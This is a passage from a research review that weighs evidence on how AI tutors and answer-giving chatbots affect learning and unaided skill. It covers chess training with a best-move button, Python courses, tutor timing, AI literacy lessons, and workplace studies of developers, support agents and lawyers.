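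### How much of the loss did AI cause?

The size of the Chinese losses is a reason for caution. Strömberg and colleagues report that monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 SD, but the figure is this large partly because averaging several subjects makes students' scores less spread out. In mathematics alone, scores fell by 0.84 SD, still more than four times the loss from direct answers in the Turkish trial. Yet the time students saved on homework was only about 5% to 6% of their weekly study time.

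The researchers reply that homework is an unusually effective kind of practice and that students who outsource it probably outsource other schoolwork too. Both points are reasonable, but the researchers have no direct record of students outsourcing other schoolwork.

Another weakness is that students had to remember in June 2025 when they first used AI, in some cases almost three years earlier. Teachers told them to check the registration dates in their apps, but nobody verified that they did. Students whose grades had slipped might have dated their AI use to the same period, which would make AI look like the cause. Some may also have turned to AI because they had already lost interest in school.

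Strömberg and colleagues argue that ordinary slumps can't explain the results, because only five students who weren't using AI saw their scores fall by more than 20% over six months. This makes illness or boredom an unlikely cause of most of the loss, but it doesn't show that the start dates are right.

Students who used AI but still spent 50 to 65 minutes on homework had exam scores similar to those of students without AI. They had not been unusually strong students beforehand. This fits the idea that AI does harm mainly when it replaces practice, as the experiments with direct answers suggested. But only a minority of experienced users worked this long, and because they chose how long to work, the comparison doesn't prove that the extra time protected them.

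The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* warned that the harm from uncontrolled AI use could outweigh the gains from carefully designed programs. The Chinese results make that a serious possibility, but they provide little evidence about coaching. Strömberg and colleagues note that tutoring tools were often free or cheap, but most students chose general chatbots.

### The same adults after a month and a year

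*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested the same 67 people over a month. Participants judged whether news headlines and images were real or fake, then discussed them with a chatbot that presented evidence and tried to persuade anyone who was wrong. The chatbot's approach was closer to giving direct answers than to coaching.

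People became 21% more accurate with the chatbot's help. But when they judged new items alone straight afterward, they were 15.3% less accurate in week 4 than at the start. Rani and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI may weaken people's ability to detect misinformation.

But people also took a test alone before each conversation with the chatbot, and those scores did not change significantly. If people had lost the skill, they should have done worse on both tests. The drop on the other test could instead reflect tiredness, or a temporary loss of effort after getting help. Each test had only about four new items, and everyone used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show how scores would have changed without it.

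*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed 114 adults for about 14 months. All had taken part in an earlier experiment in which many of them used AI for five weeks to manage stress or talk through personal problems. Dependence had not measurably risen during those five weeks, which prompted the longer follow-up.

Suh and colleagues measured problematic use (AI use that is hard to control and interferes with the rest of a person's life) only in the final survey, so the study can't show whether it increased. The study also focused on social and emotional use, which makes it a poor guide to tutoring. People who had reported stronger motives for using AI, such as escape or company, tended to report more problematic use a year later. Turning to AI to manage feelings explained more of this link than how often people used it. Frequent use is a poor measure of dependence,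 because a person who opens a chatbot every day for work may have no trouble stopping.

### What coached students did next

Brender and colleagues' study of a robotics course is one of the few to follow coached students as they moved to an unrestricted AI. For six weeks, students used either the Socratic tutor, which asked questions, or the tutor that made them improve their prompts. They then spent three weeks on a group project with a chatbot that would answer anything. The researchers grouped the 52 students who used this chatbot by their typical requests.

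| Typical requests during the project | Had the Socratic tutor | Had the prompt-improving tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations and concepts | 13 | 4 |
| Code or complete solutions | 14 | 11 |
| Finding and fixing errors, often with vague prompts | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 29 | 23 |

Students who had used the Socratic tutor were more likely than the other group to ask for explanations (45% compared with 17%). This is encouraging because the two groups had made similar kinds of requests in their last lab session. But even after six weeks of coaching, almost half of the Socratic tutor group mainly asked for code or solutions once they could get them, as did almost half of the other group.

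Because every group had a tutor, it is unclear whether the Socratic tutor encouraged questions about concepts or the other tutor discouraged them. The students who used the project chatbot were volunteers, who may have been unusually interested in AI or in need of help.

The study can't show whether either group became more dependent. Students sent an average of 21.5 prompts during the project, compared with 9.1 in the last lab session, but a three-week project calls for more help than a 75-minute lab. Brender and colleagues don't report the number of prompts separately for each tutor. They tested understanding of the project in oral exams taken in groups of four, so the results don't show what each student could do alone.

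In a study that followed students for several weeks, those with the Socratic tutor did 0.8 SD worse on the programming tasks in the first lab session than those with the other tutor. By the second session the difference was no longer significant, a change that a one-session study would have missed.

### Few records of coached users over months

In November 2026, Stanford SCALE's collection of research on AI in education included 166 randomized trials. Very few such trials follow the same coached users for months and measure how their requests for help change, how long they persist and what they can do alone.

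The Khanmigo trial in Tennessee comes closest to testing whether students become more dependent on an AI coach over time. Their use of the tutor held steady through the second year, but they used it too little for the trial to test this.

Students in Sierra Leone, who used a coach much more, asked for answers less often as the weeks passed, possibly because the coach rarely gave any. The researchers did not report what these students did later with an ordinary chatbot.

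Neither trial gives much reason to think coaching makes people dependent. But the trials can't rule out, for example, that students who use a coach every day for a year become reluctant to start a problem without it.

### What an exam can miss

In Turkey, students who had practiced with the AI coach scored about the same on an unaided exam as students who had practiced without AI. This is evidence against one kind of dependence, a large deficit right after practice. It doesn't show whether the students would have kept working on a hard homework problem without the coach, or whether they would have needed it more after a year.

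A supervised exam can't show how much a student depends on an AI coach at home, because students take it without the AI and have a strong reason to keep trying. Two students could both score 70 even if, at home, one tries each problem before asking the coach for a hint and the other opens the coach before reading the question and stops working when the website is down.

In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who described dependence on AI reported behavior like the second student's. They used chatbots constantly and handed tasks over to them, and some were distressed when a chatbot was unavailable. None of this necessarily lowers an exam score. Even the loss of persistence that Liu and colleagues measured after a single session might not appear on an exam that matters to students.

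Course grades can be an even weaker measure of dependence. In a cybersecurity course, students who used an AI tutor regularly got almost the same grades as those who used it little or not at all, according to *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026). But if students can use AI for graded work, someone who can't manage without it may do as well as someone who can.

In *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning* (2026), 112 students said beforehand how they meant to use an AI mathematics tutor. Their plans poorly predicted their behavior, and they asked for answers somewhat more often than they had expected. To measure dependence, researchers would therefore need to record what people do in ordinary work, both when the AI is available and when it isn't, rather than rely on what people say about their habits.

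## Which design choices change the outcome?

Small differences in design can change how much people learn from an AI. In a 12-week chess experiment, students with a button that revealed the best move improved less than half as much as students without it. High school students in Taipei did better on a Python exam when software matched their practice problems to their progress. Weaker evidence supports walking students through their mistakes, letting them open a tutor right away and making them think before they see a hint. A short text about AI did not clearly stop people from accepting wrong advice. Most of these experiments gave every group an AI and varied one feature, so they test design choices more directly than trials that compare a tutor with ordinary lessons.

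### A button that reveals the best move

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani recruited 216 chess club members for 12 weeks of online training at home. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, the players had trained for at least a year, about half were 18 or younger, and they could earn bonuses of up to $150. These players had more reason to improve than people paid a flat fee to solve fractions.

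All of them played against a chess program set to their level. At critical positions, a message told them there was a best move but not what it was, according to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, a description of the platform. After they moved, the program either confirmed they had found it or showed them the move they had missed and why it mattered. The researchers also gave some players, chosen at random, a button that revealed the best move and the idea behind it whenever they pressed it.

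Suppose a player could win the opponent's queen with a knight move. Every player gets a message that there is something to look for. Players with the button can see the knight move without searching, while the others have to search and see it only after they find it or play something else.

*How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, by Poulidis in INSEAD Knowledge, reports that chess players' unaided play improved by 64% over the 12 weeks if they had no button for requesting AI help, and by 30% if they had one. Knowledge at Wharton reported that the gap remained when the researchers tested the players again weeks after the training. Such a late test is unusual, since most experiments with direct answers test people within minutes or days.

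The button helped players in their practice games at first, but players without it improved steadily and eventually caught up.

Players also pressed the button more over time, from about five times per game in the first week to 11 in the last. By then they were asking for the best move every three or four moves. Few other studies have recorded the same people asking an AI for more help over several months. However, the program adjusted to each player's level. If it became stronger as players won with the button's help, harder games could explain some of the increase.

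Players with the button completed 24% fewer training games, and many said that using it made training feel less rewarding. Less practice may explain part of their smaller gain. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would have cut a 64% gain to about 49%. That would explain 15 points of the 34-percentage-point gap between the groups, and learning less per game would have to explain the other 19.

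Using the help button did the most damage in positions that were hard for a player but within reach, and made little difference in very easy or very hard ones. This fits the idea that effort is useful only when it can succeed, but it is weaker evidence than the overall gap because players chose when to press the button. Players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study lost less from having the button, but stronger players did not lose less than beginners.

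INSEAD Knowledge presents the result as a warning against giving learners control over AI help, but the harm may have come from direct answers instead. Only players with the button could see the best move before playing, so they differed from the other players in the kind of help they could get as well as in having a choice. The researchers could have separated the two by giving another group a button that offered only a hint, or by having the program reveal some best moves at times set by the program.

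The chess study also didn't test milder limits, so it can't show how well they would work. Hamsa Bastani suggested two sensible ones, making students wait 30 seconds for a hint or capping the number of requests, which might keep most of the benefit of help on demand.

According to Glessmer, even the players with the button learned more than club members who did not take part. The players who joined may have been keener, so this doesn't establish how much the training helped. But it suggests that the button reduced the benefit of a good program without making people worse at chess.

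### Opening the tutor at once or after ten minutes

Fischer and colleagues' exam-preparation experiment tested whether students should have to read alone before they can open an AI tutor. The students had 25 minutes to study an excerpt from an economics textbook. One group had only the text, another could also use the tutor throughout, and a third could open it after ten minutes. All then took a 25-question test without the text or the tutor and earned €0.25 for each correct answer.

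| Access to the tutor | Test score compared with the text-only group | Average time before first question to the tutor | Average number of questions to the tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 minutes | +0.34 SD | 5.7 minutes | 6.1 |
| Last 15 minutes | +0.13 SD | 11.2 minutes | 7.0 |

Students who had to wait for the tutor scored 0.21 SD lower than those who had it throughout, and not clearly higher than the text-only group. In the abstract, the researchers call the difference between the two tutor groups significant, but its p-value was 0.066, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The result is more credible because the researchers had preregistered the opposite prediction, so they were not looking for a reason to recommend open access.

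Students with open access read for almost six minutes before asking anything, then asked more as they went on. Students who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor opened. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the delay let confusion build up. For example, a student who misunderstands "elasticity" on the first page and has to wait may read several more pages that depend on the word before clearing it up, whereas open access would let them ask at once.

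This doesn't show that students should get help before they try a problem. They had no problems to solve while studying and didn't know the test questions, so they couldn't copy answers from the tutor. Asking about a confusing sentence differs from asking for the best chess move. The students who waited also had ten fewer minutes with the tutor, though they sent about as many questions.

The tutor mainly helped students who had done poorly on an earlier test and those who said they seldom put off studying. These differences are uncertain because the groups were small, but they would make sense if a tutor is most useful to people who need explanations and can keep reading without supervision.

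Another timing choice is whether the tutor speaks first or waits for students to ask. Rai and colleagues compared the two approaches in an experiment with 90 students and found no overall effect on computational thinking, according to Stanford SCALE. An experiment that small could easily miss a modest effect. In Tennessee, opening Khanmigo's chat by default did not detectably change how often students used it.

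### What happens after a mistake

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* reports a much larger experiment, with more than 6,000 students in 20 middle schools in the same Tennessee district. In March 2026, the students spent one math class of about 50 minutes using NUMI, a practice program built for the research. Everyone got instructional videos, practice questions and immediate feedback.

The researchers randomly gave half the students an AI tutor that led them through the solution step by step after a mistake. The others saw a worked solution instead. Separately, half of all the students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, while the rest could move on sooner. About a week later, everyone took a short unaided test on the topic they had practiced and one they had not.

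The group without AI saw the solution after each mistake, so NUMI in effect compared coaching with a direct answer given after an attempt. Suppose a student multiplies the fractions in 3/4 ÷ 1/2 and gets 3/8. A worked solution shows that the answer is 3/4 × 2, or 3/2, but the student can glance at it and move on. A tutor can ask how many halves fit into 3/4, which may help the student see why the answer has to be more than one.

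The three-in-a-row rule increased practice but not learning. Without the AI, students under the rule completed 4.6 more questions in the first exercise and spent 6.7 more minutes on it. The share who reached three correct answers in a row was 29 percentage points higher. But they got only 1.2 more questions right, so most of their extra answers were wrong. A week later, they did no better on the test than students without the rule. Some may have reached three in a row by guessing or by recognizing similar questions.

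The AI slowed students down. Under the three-in-a-row rule, students with the AI completed about three fewer questions in the first exercise than students without it. After a mistake, though, they were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right. They needed about one fewer attempt to reach a correct answer but took almost three minutes longer to reach it.

These recovery results include only students who made mistakes. The AI also offered a hint before some questions, which may have prevented some mistakes and so changed which students were compared. The researchers estimate that the early hint explains most of the AI group's small advantage after a mistake on the first question. It doesn't seem to explain all of the advantage after a mistake on the second question, so the step-by-step help probably helped too.

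On the test a week later, 40.2% of students with both the AI and the rule answered the question on the first exercise correctly, compared with 37.0% of students with the rule alone. This gain was only marginally significant (p = 0.065). The two groups did about equally well on the matching question from the topic they had not practiced, which suggests that the AI group wasn't just better at tests.

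A gain of 3 points is small, but practicing the first exercise raised scores by only about 4 points among students with neither the AI nor the rule. No tutor is likely to make a large difference in a single class.

FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor* called the AI and the three-in-a-row rule together the "winning combination". This is plausible, because the AI had no clear effect without the rule, and students who must get three right in a row have a reason to understand their mistakes. But the estimate of how much the rule changed the AI's effect is imprecise, so the experiment doesn't establish that the AI needs the rule to work. Philip Oreopoulos, the lead author, told FutureEd that the results gave some hints of a benefit but did not show that AI would be a "game changer".

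FutureEd reported that the advantage also did not extend to harder problems. This may reflect a lack of time rather than the AI teaching only simple skills. Its users worked more slowly, so they had less of the fixed class period left for the second, harder exercise.

Students used NUMI's help. Under the rule, those with the AI went through an average of 2.3 walkthroughs during the first exercise, and 42% typed at least one substantive message about math. They used the tutor more readily than students used Khanmigo, possibly because it was built into the exercise, but no group had the same tutor as an optional chat to test this.

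### Which problem comes next

A tutor can also help by choosing what students practice. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. Every student had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers until they had made a substantial effort. The researchers randomly assigned individual students to two groups. Half worked through a fixed series of problems from easy to hard, and the other half got problems that an algorithm chose for them.

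The algorithm chose each problem in three steps:

1. It estimated how well a student was doing, how fast they were learning and how well they could eventually do.
2. It updated these estimates after each problem, using the number of serious attempts and the quality of the student's conversation with the chatbot.
3. It simulated many possible series of problems, found the one that should help the student most, and assigned the first problem in that series.

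The conversations matter because two students can submit similar code but understand it very differently. Both might solve a problem on the fourth try, for example. One made three typing errors and asked the chatbot what a variable meant, while the other changed the spacing in the code and kept asking for the answer. An older program that recorded only right and wrong answers would treat them the same, but this program could give the first student a harder problem and the second another of the same difficulty.

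At the end of the course, students took a written exam in person, without digital devices. The group with personalized problems scored 0.15 SD higher (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.28). The analysis covered 770 of the 1,047 participants, excluding those who had dropped out or cheated, among others. The two groups lost similar numbers of students, so the exclusions are less worrying than in the first fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues.

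Beginners gained 0.22 SD from personalized problems, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. A fixed series of problems may suit experienced students well enough but move too fast for beginners. The gain was also larger in less selective schools (0.17 SD) than in more selective ones (0.04 SD), so personalized problems might help weaker students catch up.

Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but students with personalized problems spent about three more minutes on each, according to The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* (2026). They also asked the chatbot for more explanations and fewer answers. Both groups used the same chatbot, so its design doesn't explain the difference. Students may ask for answers partly because a problem is too hard for them, and choosing problems better could reduce those requests without changing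 the chatbot's rules.

Chung and colleagues estimate that the extra time and attempts explain nearly all of the exam gain. But they did not randomly assign how long students worked, so other differences between students could account for some of the link between practice and exam scores. If the estimate is right, the algorithm helped mainly by keeping students working rather than by teaching them more per minute.

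The researchers also describe the gain as equal to six to nine months of schooling. Like Google's estimate for Sierra Leone, this depends on an assumed rate of normal yearly progress, here 0.20 to 0.30 SD. Angel Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". Students may also improve much faster than usual in a new subject, which would make the 0.15 SD gain worth fewer months.

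The trial compared a fixed series with the whole personalized system, so it can't show which part of the system mattered. An older algorithm that didn't use the conversations might have worked just as well. Because both groups had a coaching chatbot, the trial also can't show whether coaching helped.

### Making people think before they see a hint

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they see an AI's answer, such as writing down their own guess. In *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff*, Choi, Phung and colleagues (2025) tried this in an online programming course for master's students at the University of Michigan. When students asked an AI for a hint about an error in their code, some first saw a question about the problem, which they could leave blank. One question asked them to list the steps needed for a solution and say where they were stuck.

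In the first of two randomized trials, 33 students used the hints. Those who got a question before the hint wrote better reflections than those who got one afterward, but they were less satisfied with the hints than students who got the question afterward or not at all. All three groups did about equally well on their assignments, measured by how many times students had to submit code and whether their first attempt after a hint was right.

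The trial doesn't show whether the questions helped students learn. Each group had 8 to 13 students, so the trial could have detected only a very large difference. The researchers also didn't test students later without the hints, which is when a benefit from thinking harder should appear.

In the second trial, 64 students used the hints, and all of them had to answer a question first. Some had to say what the bug might be, and others also had to say how it affected the program and how they might fix it. Students given the longer question wrote better reflections but were less satisfied. However, the researchers rated the reflections partly on whether students explained the cause and suggested a fix, so the longer question was almost certain to lead to higher ratings.

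In the first trial, satisfaction may have been lower with the longer question because the AI didn't see what students had written and sometimes gave hints that missed their main concern. The researchers fixed this for the second trial, but satisfaction was still lower. Students may just dislike the extra typing, or the hint may have told them less that was new because they had already worked out part of the problem.

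A study of a tool called LeetCoach is more encouraging but even less conclusive. In *How Does LLM-powered Coding Assistance Shape Incidental Learning?*, Tran-Le, Thomas and colleagues had 19 students solve three programming problems in about half an hour. The students could consult a chatbot only on the second problem, and it asked questions and explained concepts but did not give full solutions. Beginners passed more of the tests on the third problem than on the first, but the gains were not statistically significant.

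The study had no comparison group, so the beginners may have improved because they were solving their third similar problem in a row. The tool also never revealed a solution, so the study is more a test of coaching than of thinking before seeing an answer. Tran-Le and colleagues cite better evidence from earlier experiments, in which people learned more when an AI gave them an explanation and left them to reach their own conclusion.

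Students don't always resent this kind of friction. *HelpCoach* (2026) describes a tool that guides programmers to ask for specific help. One user said that with ChatGPT they would have just pasted in the code and copied the response. Others valued not being "spoonfed answers". But users' ratings of how well they managed their effort and sought help changed no more than those of people using an ordinary assistant.

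### Warnings and lessons about AI

Telling people about AI's weaknesses takes less effort than redesigning the tool. In a randomized study from September 2026, Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru gave some participants a short text on AI literacy before they worked with ChatGPT. According to Stanford SCALE, those who read it accepted wrong advice in 48.7% of cases, compared with 55.9% for those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. The text did lead people to reject more of ChatGPT's correct advice.

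A warning can therefore do harm even if it helps people catch errors. To be useful, it has to help them tell good advice from bad, not just make them more suspicious. Suppose an AI gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones. At the rates in the study, the warning would save people from less than one of the wrong answers. If it also led them to reject one in 50 of the right answers and answer incorrectly instead, they would get almost two more questions wrong.

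A longer lesson may work better. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 French students aged 13 to 15. Of these, 76 had attended a two-hour workshop where they learned how chatbots fail and practiced improving prompts and judging responses. Two days later, all the students solved science problems with an AI. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out important information.

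Students from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for the other students. When they used a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were not detectably more likely to reject good prompts, so the workshop seems to have taught some judgment and not just suspicion. They also scored slightly higher on the science problems.

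But the researchers assigned whole classes by school timetable, not at random, and 27 students who had attended the workshop missed the test. The students could also use the AI throughout, so their scores don't show whether they learned more science. The workshop differed from Puppart and Aru's text in length, practice, age group and task, and any of these differences could explain the better results.

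Lessons like these teach people to spot bad advice, which would not have helped the chess players. The button did show them the best move, and they already knew that using it was bad for them. One said, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." They still had trouble resisting the button, and a text about AI's mistakes does little to fix that.

### Which choices have the best evidence

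The table ranks the choices by how strongly the evidence shows that they affect unaided performance, not by the size of the effect.

| Rank | Design choice | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaving out a button that gives the answer | 64% improvement in chess, compared with 30% with the button | Changed both the kind of help and who controlled it |
| 2 | Matching the next problem to the student | +0.15 SD on an exam after five months | One trial of a whole system |
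| 3 | Walking students through mistakes | About +3 points a week later, with a three-in-a-row rule | Marginally significant, after one class |
| 4 | Opening the tutor at once | +0.21 SD over a ten-minute wait | Marginally significant, and only for reading |
| 5 | Making people think before a hint | Better reflections, no clear gain in performance | Small studies with weak or no tests of learning |
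| 6 | Giving a short warning about AI | No significant drop in accepting wrong advice | No test of learning |

The chess study ranks above the Taipei trial because its gap was large, lasted for weeks and agrees with other trials of direct answers. In the Turkish trial, students also did worse alone when the AI gave solutions on request, although GPT Tutor had an answer key as well as guardrails, so the guardrails may not explain the whole difference. The Taipei trial had more students than the chess study and changed the content of the help less, which is a reason to rank it first, but no other trial here tested personalized problems alongside a chatbot.

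Hamsa and Osbert Bastani helped run all three trials, so results from other teams would be especially useful. Li, Liu and Ye found a similar harm from direct answers at Chinese universities, which is another reason to rank the evidence of that harm first.

The NUMI experiment is by far the largest, and it gives fairly good evidence that a three-in-a-row rule adds little after a single class. Its evidence that the AI helped is weaker, because the test had only one question on each exercise and the gain could be due to chance. A larger sample can't fully make up for such a short test and so little practice.

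### Why people may like what teaches them less

Help can feel good immediately, but its effect on learning may not show until an exam weeks later. A student who asks for a hint usually wants to get unstuck, so if the AI first asks them to explain the bug, they may rate the hint lower even if explaining it would help them on the next assignment. Choi and colleagues warn that training AI models to satisfy users could therefore make the models worse at teaching.

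The chess players show that people's choices in the moment can also differ from what they want for themselves. They pressed the button more and more, but when the researchers asked which kind of training they would choose in future, the most popular answer among those who had used the button was "no tips", chosen by 40%. That option would have removed even the alerts that the more successful group had.

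Economic theory offers a reason to want fewer options, even though an extra option normally does no harm because people can ignore it. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) models a researcher who can use AI to succeed at a short project now or learn skills that will help later. If the immediate reward is tempting and resisting it takes effort, the researcher can be worse off with the AI available, even without using it. Similarly, a chess player who never presses the button may still have to decide not to press it on every difficult move.

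In Fudenberg and Levine's model, AI sometimes leads people to gain more skill rather than less. Whether the button does harm depends on how tempting it is and what people would otherwise do.

Users don't always prefer the tool that teaches them less, though. Students in Turkey and at the Chinese universities valued the coach more than the AI that gave answers, and LeetCoach's users rated it highly. These coaches helped students with the problem in front of them, whereas the reflection questions made users do extra work before getting any help. When coaching lowers satisfaction, the wait for help may matter more than the coaching itself.

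Making a tutor less convenient doesn't necessarily help students learn. In the textbook experiment, students who had to wait for the tutor did not clearly learn more than the text-only group, though they enjoyed preparing for the test more. Students in all groups thought it best to read for about 16 minutes before using a tutor, but those with open access started after about six and did best. A developer who followed students' beliefs about good study habits would have chosen the wrong design.

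User ratings can be misleading outside education too. Stanford SCALE reports that in a September 2026 study by Lai and colleagues, deliberately biased AI assistants improved or maintained people's performance on tasks such as fact-checking, but people found them less helpful. The study measured performance with the AI, so it doesn't show that people learned more.

Clicks are no better a guide than ratings. A company that tracked only how often people used the chess button would have seen requests more than double and might have called the button a success. It would have learned more by occasionally testing people without the button.

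The chess players' answers also suggest a compromise in which people could remove the answer button before a session and keep it off until the end. They would make the choice while thinking about what they want to learn, not while stuck on a hard move. ChatGPT's study mode has no such lock for most users. None of these experiments tested such a lock, and the people who most need it might not choose it.

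## Do the findings hold for adults at work?

The findings from schools probably hold for adults who are learning something new at work, but it is less clear that AI makes people lose skills they already have. Developers who used AI to work with an unfamiliar programming library understood the library less well afterward than developers who worked without AI. When an AI used by customer-support agents stopped working, the agents were still faster than before they had it. Evidence from doctors is mixed. No published workplace experiment appears to have compared a coaching AI with one that gives direct answers, so advice to employers about coaching has to rely mostly on experiments with students.

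### Why work is different from school

A teacher sets fraction homework so that students will learn, not because anyone needs the answers. But a company that asks an employee to run the payroll needs the payroll done. If that takes 10 minutes with a direct answer and 40 with coaching, the direct answer may be more helpful even if the employee learns nothing.

Students also lose access to the AI in exams, which happens in few jobs. An employer may care more about how well people work with the AI than how well they work without it.

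The main argument for keeping skills anyway is that someone has to check the AI's output. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) points out that people can catch mistakes in AI-written code only if they can understand code. How much this matters depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI makes 20 serious mistakes in 1,000 tasks. An employee who understands the work catches 15 of them and one who doesn't catches five, so understanding prevents ten mistakes. If a better AI makes only two mistakes and both employees catch the same proportions, understanding prevents one. Preventing one mistake may still justify the training if that mistake could kill a patient, but not if it would only make an email clumsy.

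Having a person check the AI's work doesn't always help, either. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two did alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better at the task than the AI, so a little skill may not be enough to make someone a useful checker.

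AI systems can also fail completely. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes how more reliable systems can erode the skills people need when those systems fail. It also draws on the idea that workers pay for general training through lower wages, because they can take the skills to another employer. So employees may have more reason to stay in practice than the company has to keep them in practice.

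Unaided skill therefore still matters in some jobs where the AI is always available, but not for every task. It matters most where mistakes have serious consequences and a skilled person can catch them, or where work has to continue when the AI fails.

### Developers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin tested 52 developers who wrote Python code every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that printed every second while other functions ran. Everyone could read instructions and search the web. A randomly chosen half also had an assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution.

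They all then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without the AI. According to Anthropic, those who had used the AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, but with only 26 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3.

People with the AI finished only about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be due to chance, and some spent up to 11 minutes interacting with the assistant. However, everyone with the AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time, a difference that might matter more to an employer than the quiz scores.

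The gap was largest on questions about debugging, a skill people need for checking AI-written code. The typical developer without the AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical AI user ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors without AI helped people learn.

The researchers also watched recordings of the AI users and sorted them by how they had used it.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
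|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

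The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, close to the score of developers without the AI. This result resembles the fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which the deficit seemed to be among people who took answers. But here too, people chose how to use the AI, so those who kept asking it to fix their code may have scored lowest because they were already lost. Each group is also tiny. If one of the two people in the top row had scored 20 points lower, their average would have dropped by ten points.

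Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research in its fellowship program. Anthropic sells coding tools, so it had little commercial reason to want to find that AI users learn less. The suggestion that people can avoid this problem by using AI differently is more convenient for the company, and the evidence for it is weaker.

The developers had little reason to learn Trio, because they earned a flat $150 and the researchers told them to work as fast as they could. Employees who expected to use the library again might have studied the AI's code more carefully. On the other hand, Shen and Tamkin expect bigger losses with AI agents that do whole tasks, because people using them don't even have to work out what to ask. This is plausible, but their study used only a chat assistant.

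One commentator quoted by InfoQ (2026) fairly objected that the experiment measured how well people learned something new, not whether they became worse programmers. The result is still relevant to work, because many developers have to learn new tools throughout their careers. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found a similar pattern in programming courses, where AI raised test scores significantly only when students could still use it during the test.

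### Customer-support agents during an outage

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found signs that customer-service agents learned from an AI that gave direct answers. The study covered 5,172 agents who answered questions about business software by chat. The AI followed each conversation and suggested replies, which agents could send, edit or ignore.

The company introduced the AI tool to different agents at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who didn't yet. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled improved by about 30%. With the tool, agents two months into the job did as well as agents without it who had been there for more than six months.

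Occasional outages let the researchers check whether these gains came entirely from following the AI's suggestions. On September 10, 2020, for example, an engineer crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could handle, and agents had to handle almost all chats without suggestions.

Suppose a chat took 40 minutes before the company introduced the AI and 35 minutes with it. During an outage, chats should stay shorter than 40 minutes if the agents had learned from the AI's suggestions, but take 40 minutes again if they had only been passing them on, or longer if they had also lost skill.

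During outages, chats still took about 15% to 25% less time than before agents had the AI, compared with about 10% to 15% less when it was working. It would be odd for agents to benefit more from the AI when it was off, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that different kinds of chats may have come in during outages. The change over time is more informative. Agents who had used the AI for only a month were hardly faster during an outage than before they had it, but after three months they were clearly faster.

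Only agents who had followed many of the AI's suggestions from the start showed this improvement. Those who often ignored them were no faster during outages, even after months with the tool. This fits the idea that agents learned by trying the suggestions and seeing how customers responded, although agents who followed advice may also have been keener to improve.

The estimates are also imprecise because outages were rare and did not happen at random. The researchers had no record of whether each chat solved the customer's problem, and shorter chats are not always better. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that AI improved agents' interactions with customers without solving more of the customers' problems.

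The results are still evidence against the idea that direct answers always worsen unaided performance. A suggested reply can show a support agent how to diagnose a problem or calm an annoyed customer, so the answer contains the method. In Lira and colleagues' cover-letter experiments, people also learned from finished examples. Support agents also see how the customer reacts to the reply, while most students who copy an answer get no such feedback.

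Agents also followed more of the AI's suggestions over time. Even the most skilled agents did so, although the quality of their chats fell slightly with the AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say these agents may have relied on it too much. If so, people can learn from a tool and still rely on it more than is good for their work.

### Lawyers and a business problem

Junior workers don't always keep the gains they make with AI. Riva and colleagues describe a randomized trial by Autor and colleagues with 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms. An AI drafting assistant improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers'. After three months, the lawyers marked up a draft without AI. On that task, the benefit was concentrated among the senior lawyers, and the juniors showed no average gain.

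This doesn't mean the juniors lost skill. But the task was close to what lawyers do when they check an AI's draft, so it is a more useful test for an employer than a quiz. Senior lawyers may have learned more because they could tell which of the AI's changes were improvements and why.

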